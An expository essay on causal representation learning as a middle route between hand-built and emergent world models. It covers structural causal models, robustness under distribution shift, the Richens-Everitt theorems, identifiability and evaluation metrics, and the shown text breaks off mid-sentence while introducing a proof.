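# Causal representation learning as a middle route between explicit and emergent world models

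## Hand-built models, emergent models and the proposal to learn causal ones

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as the pixels of a photograph, both the variables that make up the scene and the causal relations among them. Its proponents hope to give AI systems models of their surroundings that hold up when circumstances change and don't have to be written by hand. Judging this proposal requires knowing the two other ways to get a world model and what is wrong with each.

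### Written models and emergent ones

A world model is an internal model that a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The idea predates its current popularity. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) recounts that Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module, the world model, which learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. People now apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

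In a simplified version of an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026), a robot's camera films a table with two blocks on it, one red and one blue. The red block can push the blue one.

An explicit world model is one whose variables and rules people have written down. For the table, an engineer would declare the positions of the two blocks as variables and write a rule for how far a push moves the blue one. Anyone with the training can read such a model, check its assumptions and work out where it stops applying. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, cites controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as cases where engineers have built such models. The paper also says that people may not be able to write an accurate enough model for systems that deal with human users, the world economy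 or a sensitive ecosystem.

A hand-built model also needs someone to supply its inputs. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person had to sit at the board because the machine could neither recognise the pieces nor move them. The program contained all the rules of chess but had no way to connect them to a camera image.

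An emergent world model forms inside a network trained for prediction or control, without anyone naming its variables in advance. The standard example comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which a network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave the network a board, but its internal activity came to encode the board's state, and the experimenters could change its predictions by altering that encoding. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) lists similar findings for chess, and for space and time in large language models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such models. It proves that any agent able to generalise across a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

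Emergent models are attractive because they need no expert labour and grow with the data. But they lack labelled variables that anyone could inspect, and there is no assurance that they are right. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the Othello network still relies on a variety of brittle heuristics, despite its internal board. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three leading learned models on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and found that none solved its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics, even when it earned a high reward.

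The meanings of "explicit" and "emergent" vary. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a model "explicit" if it runs an internal simulation, no matter who or what wrote the simulation's rules. Li and colleagues use "emergent" only for models that are not already present in some simple form in the network's output. The boundary of explicit models has also become less clear, because the method in *One Life to Learn* (2025) automatically infers an environment's rules but still expresses them as readable code.

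### The two blocks as a structural causal model

The middle route borrows its formal language from the study of causation, and the table is enough to introduce it. Suppose each block is 5 centimetres wide and the blue one starts out touching the right-hand side of the red one. A robot arm shoves the red block to the right and stops. The blue block glides on a little before friction halts it. Let R be the final position of the red block and B that of the blue one, both measured in centimetres from the left end of the table to the centre of the block. Then:

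R := U

B := R + 5 + V

U is the position where the arm happens to stop, say between 10 and 40. V is the length of the glide, say between 0 and 20, and is independent of U. The equations form a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. Each equation, or the conditional distribution it implies, is called a mechanism. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, which runs in one direction only. Algebraically, R = B − 5 − V also holds, but moving the blue block along the table does not move the red one.

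An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest as they were. If someone picks up the blue block after it has stopped and puts it down at 60, the second equation becomes B := 60 and the first does not change. This is a perfect intervention because B no longer depends on its cause. If someone polishes the table so that every glide doubles, the second equation becomes B := R + 5 + 2V. This is a soft intervention because the mechanism changes but the blue block's position still depends on the red one's.

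Seeing the blue block at a position and putting it there support different inferences about the red one. An observer who sees the blue block come to rest at 60 can infer that the red one stopped between 35 and 40, since no glide exceeds 20. An observer who has put the blue block at 60 by hand learns nothing about the red one, which could be anywhere from 10 to 40. A purely statistical model of the joint distribution of R and B supports the inference in the first case but provides no way to determine that it fails in the second.

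We can also use the equations to work out what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the red block stopped at 20 and the blue one at 32, so the glide was 7. If the red block had stopped at 30 instead, all else equal, the blue one would have stopped at 42. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen break this reasoning into three steps: infer the noise from what happened, change the equation, and compute the result.

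The robot, however, observes only images, not R and B themselves. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 12,288 numbers, none of which is the position of a block. R and B are latent variables, which help generate the data but have not been recorded. The unknown process that turns them into an image x, here through the lighting, lens and sensor, is called the mixing function g, so x = g(R, B). The term "mixing function" comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, an older field that studies how to separate mixed signals. An encoder, h, is a learned function that estimates the latent variables from the image.

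Ideally, h would return R and B. But a trained encoder might just as well return R + B and R − B, from which a decoder could still reconstruct every picture exactly. The problem of identifiability is whether the data can rule out such mixtures, and much of the field's theory deals with it.

### Making the variables the thing to be learned

Most methods of causal inference don't face this difficulty because they start with a table whose columns already have names, such as dose, age and recovery, and determine which column affects which. *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) observes that most work on causality takes the causal variables as given, and calls discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations a central problem for AI. In the blocks example, the usual methods could determine whether there is an arrow from R to B, but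 given only the pixels, they would have no sensible variables to draw arrows between.

The same paper places causal models between the differential equations of physics and statistical models. Experts have to supply the differential equations, which describe a system thoroughly. Statistical models need little expertise but support predictions only while conditions stay fixed. Schölkopf and colleagues want to learn causal models from data, with "weak and generic assumptions" in place of expert knowledge.

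Two such assumptions guide most of the work. The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that changing one mechanism of a system does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Polishing the table changes how far the blue block glides but does not affect the arm, and a complete record of where the arm tends to stop gives no clue about how slippery the table is. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats these as two separate principles and questions whether the one about information is always useful. Similar things share causal properties, so a learner that has watched the blue block glide can infer a good deal about a green block of the same wood. If it applied the information principle strictly, it would discard that knowledge. The objection does not apply to the principle about influence, which is what makes an intervention local.

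According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which builds on that locality, a change in conditions usually changes only a few mechanisms. This claim has content only for the right variables and the right causal direction. For example, one can write the joint distribution of the two blocks' positions as p(R) · p(B | R), which follows the causal order, or as p(B) · p(R | B), which reverses it. Both are mathematically correct, but polishing the table changes only p(B | R) in the first and both factors in the second. The blue block can now end up as far out as 85, when the maximum used to be 65, so p(B) changes. A blue block at rest at 60 is now compatible with a red one anywhere from 15 to 40, rather than only from 35 to 40, so p(R | B) changes too.

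A learner can apply this reasoning in reverse. Suppose it has several environments, meaning datasets each collected under one fixed set of mechanisms, such as pictures taken before the polishing and pictures taken after it. Among all the ways of dividing the images into variables and ordering them, it can prefer those that explain the difference between environments with few changes. In *From Observation to Insight* (2026), Posner, Lei and Schölkopf regard this as the lasting lesson of the field. They argue that the variables worth having are those governed by mechanisms with the right structure, and they put less weight on any particular theorem.

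### What a causal world model would contain

The 2021 proposal concerned representations in general. Kori and Russo apply it to world models and describe the task as avoiding two "unhelpful extremes": treating the world model as an unstructured black box with no explicit variables or mechanisms, and assuming that somebody has already specified the right ones.

The proposed causal world model consists of a space of observations, a space of actions, a space of structured latent states, a probability distribution that links these over time, and a utility function that scores actions and states against a goal. To predict the next image, an inference model first turns the current image into a state, which lists the entities, their attributes and the relations between pairs of entities, such as a red block leaning on a blue one. A transition model then predicts the next state from that state and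 an action, and a prediction model turns the next state back into an image. Averaging over the unobserved states gives the probability of the next image given the current image and the action.

Nothing so far makes the transition model causal. Kori and Russo specify that it gives the effect of an action only if every action had some chance of occurring in every relevant state, and if the actions were random or at least shared no unrecorded cause with the outcome. Suppose the operator shoves the red block harder on days when the table is freshly polished, and the state does not record the polish. The learned transition will then mix the effect of the polish into the effect of the shove. It may predict well as long as the operator keeps to the habit, but its predictions will be misleading for a robot that chooses its own shoves. The definition is a specification, and Kori and Russo leave an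 algorithm and experiments to future work.

Safety could depend a good deal on whether anyone can meet such a specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom. Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, possibly produced with the help of machine learning, are two levels higher. Experts need variables they can recognise to carry out such an audit, and a method that could extract these from raw data would provide the variables that the black box lacks.

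### The case as an argument

The literature does not set out the case for the middle route as a single argument. The following is a reconstruction, pieced together from what Schölkopf and colleagues and later authors claim or take for granted. It needs five premises:

1. A model with the right mechanisms stays accurate when conditions change.
2. Data can determine what the variables and mechanisms are.
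3. Existing methods find them in practice.
4. There is a checkable sense in which a learned variable is causal.
5. What people must still assume is less than a hand-written model would require, or easier to check.

If all five hold, an AI system could have a world model that nobody specified by hand and that stays reliable under distribution shift (when the conditions of use differ from those of training).

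The argument needs each premise for a different reason. Premise 1 explains why we would want a causal model. Premise 2 is a mathematical claim, and it could be true while premise 3 is false if the theorems assume data that no laboratory can collect or optimisation that no network carries out. Without premise 4, a method might return variables that pass every statistical test but that nobody is justified in intervening on.

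Premises 2 and 5 are in tension. The learner can recover R and B much more easily if it is told that there are exactly two objects, that the camera never moves, and that in one batch of pictures somebody moved only the blue block. But a person had to know each of those facts about the table beforehand.

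## Why a causal model should stay accurate when conditions change

The first premise is that a model with the right mechanisms stays accurate when conditions change. A system is reliable here if its error stays below a stated bound both under distribution shift and when its own actions change what it observes. The second condition matters because a model trained on observations of others may have no data on what happens when someone acts on its predictions.

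### Causal features and full causal models

Three variables in a chain are enough to test the premise in miniature. Let X1 be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting disease and X2 a symptom score, all measured relative to the average patient:

Y := X1 + N1

X2 := Y + N2

N1 and N2 are independent, normally distributed noise terms with mean zero. N1 has variance 1, and in the training data N2 has variance 0.25. A doctor knows X1 and X2 and wants to predict Y. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the actual value of Y.

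X1 alone estimates Y with an error of 1, and X2 alone estimates it with an error of 0.25. The best predictor weights each by its precision (one divided by the error), so X2 gets four times the weight of X1 and the predictor is 0.2·X1 + 0.8·X2. Its error is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.2.

Now the doctor moves to a hospital where the staff score symptoms less carefully, and the variance of N2 rises to v. This is a soft intervention on X2. The old predictor's error becomes 0.04 + 0.64v, while a predictor that uses only the cause, X1, still has an error of 1 for any v. But the old predictor has the lower error until v reaches 1.5, six times its training value.

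A full causal model contains both equations and both noise variances. Given the new variance of 1.5, it recalculates the weights as 0.6 for X1 and 0.4 for X2, which gives an error of 0.6. When this variance is v, the error is v/(1 + v), which is always below 1.

| Variance of N2 | Trained predictor, weights fixed | Cause only | Full causal model, given the new variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
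| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6.44 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

A model that uses only causal features ignores the symptom permanently, while a full causal model uses it to the extent that it currently helps prediction.

One advantage of the cause-only predictor is that it needs no information about the shift. Nastl and Hardt (2024) set out the theory in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* If the features include every direct cause of the target, and the new conditions come from interventions on the features alone, then a predictor built on the causes has the lowest worst-case error, however large the interventions are. In exchange for this protection, the doctor in the example accepts an error of 1 instead of 0.2 for as long as nothing changes. The protection also does not extend to changes in the mechanism of Y itself. If the disease becomes more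 variable and the variance of N1 rises to 4, the cause-only predictor's error rises to 4, while the trained predictor's rises only to 0.32.

The same problem is more serious when the system acts. Suppose it prescribes a drug that suppresses symptoms without treating the disease, and the drug forces X2 to −5 in a patient with X1 = 0. The trained predictor then estimates the severity at −4, which would be a large improvement, but the average for such patients is still 0. A causal model treats the prescription as a perfect intervention, so it removes the arrow from Y to X2 and predicts severity from X1 alone.

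All this assumes that the model not only has the right mechanisms but can also identify what has changed. Suppose it has only unlabelled records from the new hospital, with X1 and X2 but not Y. It can calculate the variance of X2 − X1, which is the sum of the two noise variances and was 1.25 in training. If the variance is now 2.5, the symptom scores may have become noisier (v = 1.5), or the disease itself may have become more variable (N1 now has variance 2.25). The weight on X2 should fall to 0.4 in the first case and rise to 0.9 in the second. If the model attributes the change to noisier scores when the disease has actually become more variable, its error is 0.85, compared with 0.25 if it had kept the old weights.

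*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents these shifts as interventions on a causal model, and its planner maintains a joint probability distribution over the current state and domain. A causal model may also need less relearning, because only the affected mechanisms have to be updated. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares a model that follows the causal direction with one that reverses it, and finds that the causal one adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause.

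### Sixteen prediction tasks

Causal features performed poorly in their largest test on real data. For this test, Nastl and Hardt assembled 16 classification tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, so a model can be trained on some and tested on a new one. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups.

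Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, with help from published research and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set also included features with plausible effects, or with effects in both directions. Of the 25 features for diabetes, 4 were causal (such as education and former smoking) and 17 arguably causal (such as obesity, which can both promote diabetes and result from its treatment). Another 6, such as high blood pressure, were anti-causal, meaning that the disease affects them. Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift.

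In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were the most accurate, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new one. The arguably causal set also beat the strictly causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the majority label. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

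Causal learning methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation whose best predictor is the same in every environment, never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The PC algorithm for causal discovery returned any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. To check their own sorting of the features, Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions came from a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tests, one of the clearest causes in the study.

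In the example's terms, the study compared X1 alone with X1 and X2 together. It did not test a full causal model with information about what had changed, so it does not refute that version of the premise. Part of the result also follows from the arithmetic when shifts are mild, and Nastl and Hardt's synthetic experiments confirm that causal features do better only when the shift is strong. But mild shifts do not easily explain another of their findings. The drop in accuracy between old and new domains should have been smaller for causal features, but in 7 tasks it was significantly larger than when all features were used. Causal features had the smaller drop only in the hospital mortality task, where the model was predicting the majority label. Accuracy can fall because a new population contains more hard cases, but a more natural reading is that the relation between the supposed causes and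 the target had changed.

In one of two replies to that reading, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the plots of how much each feature's relation to the target shifts. In the three datasets with the largest gaps, many features labelled causal, such as race in the income task and age in the public health coverage task, shifted the most, while many labelled non-causal hardly shifted at all. They infer that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both features and target. They also ran a synthetic test in which the effect of the non-causal features reversed between training and use, and the causal predictor performed better. However, their equation for the target includes these non-causal features as inputs, so they would be causes if it were read as a structural equation. The test therefore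 shows that dropping an unstable feature helps, whether or not it is labelled causal.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable influences both the features and the target. If that variable's distribution differs between environments, the relation between features and target changes even though every mechanism stays the same. In one of their simulations, the target rises with the feature inside each environment, but a regression on the pooled data finds that it falls. Methods that search for invariant relations gave the same wrong result. Adding a covariate that carries information about the hidden variable helped, even though it was not a cause, which would explain why more features do better. In their conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, boosted trees score 69.9% in new domains with causal features,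 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. For three of the other four methods compared, the arguably causal set scores slightly higher than the full one.

Both replies defend the theory by pointing to its conditions, as did Nastl and Hardt, who say their results do not contradict it. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) had already stated the main condition for invariance, which is that the data must record every driver of the outcome that may change. I don't think this defence fully supports the practical claim, because a user who picks causal features from expert knowledge will usually be in the same position as Nastl and Hardt, with some causes missing and no way to tell which. Nastl and Hardt also raise a more basic doubt, that the mechanisms may not be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee,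 but much less so in California.

A few labelled examples from the new conditions can help a learner choose between candidate predictors that use different features. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different in that population, and a second may or may not. Using only the causes is safe, but keeping the second symptom might give better predictions. For linear regression, they prove that a learner can benefit from a list of candidates if the gap in error between the best candidate and the rest exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the number of labelled examples. Below that threshold, no algorithm can reliably exploit the list. Large shifts tend to create large gaps, so causal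 knowledge is more useful when the shift is large. In the earlier example, the gap between the cause-only and trained predictors is 5.44 at v = 10, which a handful of labelled patients would be enough to detect. At v = 1.6 the gap is only 0.06, so choosing the wrong predictor would add little error.

Some recent papers report better results from using causal structure as a soft preference instead of a filter. *CAFE* (2026), a system that constructs new features under causal guidance, kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance on US census data when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three shifts, a correlation-based method performed worse than the raw features. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) also reports better predictions on shifted tabular data from features chosen partly for stability. These gains are encouraging,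 but they don't show that a model should discard every feature that isn't a cause.

### What a robust agent must know

The theory is much stronger for full causal models, and it holds in both directions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision whose utility depends on the environment's state. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best any policy could achieve. In their setting, a regret bound of δ means that the regret is at most δ under every shift in a large set.

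The set of shifts consists of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, and random mixtures of these. A local intervention applies a fixed rule to a variable's value, regardless of the values of other variables. For example, it might set the value to a constant, add 3 to it or swap yes and no. Richens and Everitt chose such rules because one can state them without knowing the causal graph. The agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here it would also need if it had to identify the shift itself.

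One of their theorems makes premise 1 precise. Given a causal model that includes all common causes, one can find the best policy under any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities are slightly off, the regret grows in proportion to the error. This was already known for exact models. The new result is the converse, that if an agent meets the regret bound, its policy encodes an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility.

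*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) illustrates the reasoning with a small example. A and B are variables that can each be 0 or 1. The agent picks 0 or 1 and earns a point if its pick equals A. The probability that A is 0 is 0.7 when B is 0 and 0.1 when B is 1. An experimenter knows neither probability and sees only the agent's picks.

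1. The experimenter announces that B is fixed at 0. A is then probably 0, so the agent picks 0.
2. The experimenter announces a mixture: with probability q, B is fixed at 0, and otherwise A is fixed at 1. Picking 0 now wins with probability 0.7q, and picking 1 wins with probability 1 − 0.7q.
3. The experimenter varies q and watches for the point where the agent changes its pick. For a perfect agent this is q = 5/7, where the two options are equally good.
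4. At that point the unknown probability must equal 1/(2q), which gives 0.7.
5. The same procedure with B fixed at 1 gives a different probability for A, 0.1. So B affects A.

The experimenter has recovered a causal link and its strength from the agent's choices alone. If the agent is allowed a regret of 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, and the estimate of 0.7 could instead fall anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that the error in the recovered model grows linearly with regret when regret is small. This error can hide weak causal links. The theorem doesn't cover tasks where one policy is best under every shift, or a measure-zero set of finely balanced environments.

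Their example of such an agent is a doctor who transfers to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them and has to make good decisions from the start. According to the theorem, the doctor therefore needs a good approximation of how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

The original proof covers only decisions that do not influence the environment, which leaves out the second half of the definition of reliability. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. Its results apply, for example, to an agent that runs a garden sprinkler and so partly determines whether the grass is wet. The paper also extends the result to several agents in one environment and to sequences of decisions under partial observation.

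### New goals in an unchanged environment

*General agents contain world models* concerns agents that face new goals while the environment stays the same. The proof again relies on forced choices. The agent has to choose between two goals, such as "take this action in this state n times and arrive in state s′ at most k times" and "do so more than k times". Its first move reveals which goal is easier to reach, and varying k then pins down the probability P of arriving in s′. If the agent can handle goals with up to n sub-goals, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the estimate of P is off by at most

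√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the average error fell with n at the same rate, although the agents failed some goals completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. By contrast, an agent that only optimises its next step need not contain a world model.

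Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose a robot has a table of joint probabilities for where a red block and a blue block will end up after each possible shove. It can use the table to plan for any arrangement of the blocks. But the table does not determine which block's position depends on the other's, so the robot can't use it to predict what would happen if someone glued the blue block down. Kori and Russo make a related complaint that much of this literature still treats a world model mainly as a transition model.

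### Consequences for emergent models

Richens and Everitt argue that their theorems justify causal representation learning, because strong robustness is impossible without a causal model. But the theorems hold for any architecture and training method. A network trained only for control, with no causal variables in its design, would also have to encode the causal structure if it met the bound. So robustness alone is no reason to prefer the middle route to an emergent model that is already robust.

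High reward on one task does not satisfy this condition, however, and an agent that copes with only some of the shifts needs only part of the causal model. Training also can't supply what the data do not determine. As Richens and Everitt point out, a joint distribution of features and labels does not in general determine whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, so a learner that needs to know this to adapt cannot do so from that distribution alone. More data of the same kind will not help. *Causality in the human niche* makes this point about confounding, which takes expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions, to resolve.

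The causal knowledge would not be readable either. The theorems show that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but they do not show where the model is in the network's weights, and *General agents contain world models* explicitly leaves open whether the agent uses it for planning. An auditor would have to extract the model by asking a long series of questions about hypothetical shifts or goals, and would first need reason to believe that the agent is robust.

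Posing these questions requires a set of named variables. Richens and Everitt start from a set of environment variables that includes all common causes. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume for their extraction algorithm that the experimenter knows this set, the utility function and the variables immediately around the decision. In the two-block example, someone must identify R and B before announcing that the blue block is fixed at 60. A robot that sees only pixels might meet the regret bound, and its policy would then encode how R affects B, but the theorem doesn't show how to find R and B in the pixels.

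## What it means to recover the true variables, and why observation alone does not suffice

The second premise is that data can determine what the variables and mechanisms are. Whether data can rule out mixtures of the two blocks' positions, such as R + B and R − B, depends on the learner's assumptions. The definition of identifiability makes this dependence precise.

### Different models, same data

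A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting θ of its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two settings that give the same distribution of observations must be the same setting:

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

A simulated coin is an example of a model whose parameters cannot be recovered from observation. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1 with σ = 2 as for μ = 2 with σ = 4. Running the computer longer or using a better algorithm to fit the model would not distinguish the two, because the problem lies in the model itself.

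In causal representation learning, the parameters include the mixing function g and the distribution of the latent variables z. Suppose a rival model uses m(z) as its latent variables, where m is some invertible map. It can generate the same images by first undoing m and then applying g. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) counts such a rival as admissible if its mixing function and its latent distribution both belong to the classes that the learner allows. Even unlimited data cannot rule out the maps m that meet both conditions. A learner can shrink this set of maps by allowing fewer mixing functions or fewer distributions.

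Some of the ambiguity that images leave is harmless, such as whether R is measured in centimetres or inches, or which block is listed first. Researchers therefore usually ask for identifiability up to an equivalence class, meaning that any two models with the same data distribution must agree except for a stated set of changes.

### A rotation that no data can detect

A harmful ambiguity already appears with two variables. Let Z1 be the position of a block and Z2 the brightness of a lamp, and suppose they are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

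W1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2

W2 = (Z2 − Z1)/√2

W1 and W2 are also independent standard normal variables, because the joint density of Z1 and Z2 depends only on Z1² + Z2², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. A model with W1 and W2 as its latent variables, and a decoder that rotates them back before drawing the image, gives every possible image the same probability as the true model, so collecting more images cannot help distinguish the two.

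The two sets of variables respond differently when somebody acts. If a robot pushes the block by one unit, W1 rises by about 0.71 and W2 falls by about 0.71. To raise W1 by one unit without changing W2, a planner has to move the block by about 0.71 and brighten the lamp by about 0.71, because neither W1 nor W2 corresponds to a single object.

Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, which explains many measurements as linear mixtures of a few hidden factors. A normal distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of a mixing matrix.

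When the mixing is linear, independent latent variables can be recovered if they are not normally distributed. For example, two independent variables that are uniformly distributed over the same range fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes the new coordinates dependent, because when one is at its extreme, the other must be at its midpoint. A learner that looks for independent coordinates can therefore find the original axes, up to order and scale. Linear independent component analysis uses this principle, but it does not directly apply to camera images, because a camera mixes the variables nonlinearly.

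### Degrees of recovery

Theorems differ in how much ambiguity they leave about the true variables. The table below is ordered roughly from the weakest recovery to the strongest. In it, L is the brightness of a lamp over the table that holds the two blocks.

| Recovery up to | What a method might return | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | R³ + B and B³ − R | Do two images show the same state? |
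| An affine map (weighted sums plus constants) | 2R + B + 3 and R − B | Which state lies halfway between two others? |
| A rotation | 0.71(R + B) and 0.71(B − R) | How far apart are two states? |
| Blocks | One group of coordinates for R and B together, another for L | Did the light change, or did the objects move? |
| Permutation and separate rescaling | B³ and −2R | Which variable changed? |

The order is loose because recovery up to blocks allows any invertible mixing within a block, which destroys the distances that a rotation preserves. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes block-level recovery as weaker than recovery of single variables but often more realistic.

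Block-level recovery is enough for some causal questions. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider estimating the effect of one recorded variable on another when hidden variables influence both. The analyst has to adjust for the hidden variables but doesn't have to tell them apart, so recovering any invertible mixture of them is sufficient.

Even the strongest level in the table does not answer every causal question. Rescaling here can mean any invertible function of a single variable, and averages depend on the scale. Suppose the blue block glides 0 or 10 centimetres with equal probability on one table and always 6 centimetres on another. Moving from the first table to the second raises the average glide from 5 to 6. If the learned coordinate is the square of the glide, the same change lowers the average from 50 to 36, so even the sign of the effect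 is wrong. Yao and colleagues conclude that estimating an average effect on a latent outcome requires measuring that outcome directly or having some other additional information. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that one measure of how strongly one latent variable influences another does not depend on the scale.

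The coordinates are also unlabeled, so someone still has to look at what changes in the picture when one coordinate varies and work out that this coordinate represents the red block.

### Two scores and what they miss

Most experiments report one of two scores, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) or R-squared. To compute MCC, researchers correlate every true variable with every learned coordinate, choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest total absolute correlation, and average the absolute correlations over the pairs. R-squared is the share of a true variable's variance that a regression on the learned coordinates can explain. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark built from simulated scenes, uses MCC for single variables and R-squared for blocks of variables, and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) divides them similarly.

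The rotated block and lamp have an R-squared of 1, because Z1 and Z2 are exact weighted sums of W1 and W2. But each true variable has a correlation of 0.71 with each learned coordinate, so the MCC is 0.71. The gap can widen with more variables. If every learned coordinate mixes 16 independent variables in equal proportions, R-squared can still be 1 while the MCC is 0.25. A high R-squared with a low MCC usually means the encoder has kept the information but not separated the variables.

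A high MCC is harder to interpret when the true variables are correlated, as causally related ones usually are. If the red block's stopping points and the blue block's glides are uniformly distributed, R and B have a correlation of 0.83. An encoder that returned 2R + B and R + 2B would mix both blocks into each coordinate but still have an MCC of 0.98. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove that the MCC of a linearly mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation between the true variables becomes extreme. Small samples also inflate the MCC. In one of their tests, with half as many learned coordinates as samples, random noise scored 0.83. They recommend reporting a random encoder's score alongside the trained encoder's.

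R-squared can also mislead when the true variables are causally related. Yao and colleagues trained an encoder to isolate one of three such variables. Its output predicted that variable with an R-squared of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two with 0.75 and 0.80, only because they were related to the first. When they deliberately mixed the other two variables into the output, R-squared was still 0.94 for the target but fell to 0.54 and 0.66 for the other two. By these numbers, the contaminated encoder might seem the cleaner one. Their alternative score, which tests whether a learned coordinate still depends on each true variable when the others are held fixed, detected the contamination.

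The meaning of MCC also varies between papers. In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026), MCC is an average of R-squared values from small neural networks and does not require a one-to-one pairing. All these scores require the true values of the latent variables, so nobody can compute them for a robot that has only camera images.

### Two impossibility results

Linear independent component analysis works because few linear maps keep non-normal variables independent, but many nonlinear maps also keep them independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent components.

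One construction uses only two pixels, with brightness x1 and x2. The first coordinate is x1, and the second is the percentile of x2 among all images with the same x1. That percentile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever x1 is, so it is independent of x1, and the two coordinates together determine both pixels. The brightness of any single pixel therefore qualifies as one of the original sources if independence is the only test.

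Twenty years later, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues brought the problem to the attention of deep learning researchers in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Many researchers then hoped that a network would find the separate factors behind a set of images, such as shape, colour and position, if its training encouraged independent coordinates. They proved (Theorem 1) that for any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one, almost everywhere.

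The proof extends the rotation from normal variables to all others. Take two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, with values 0.80 and 0.50:

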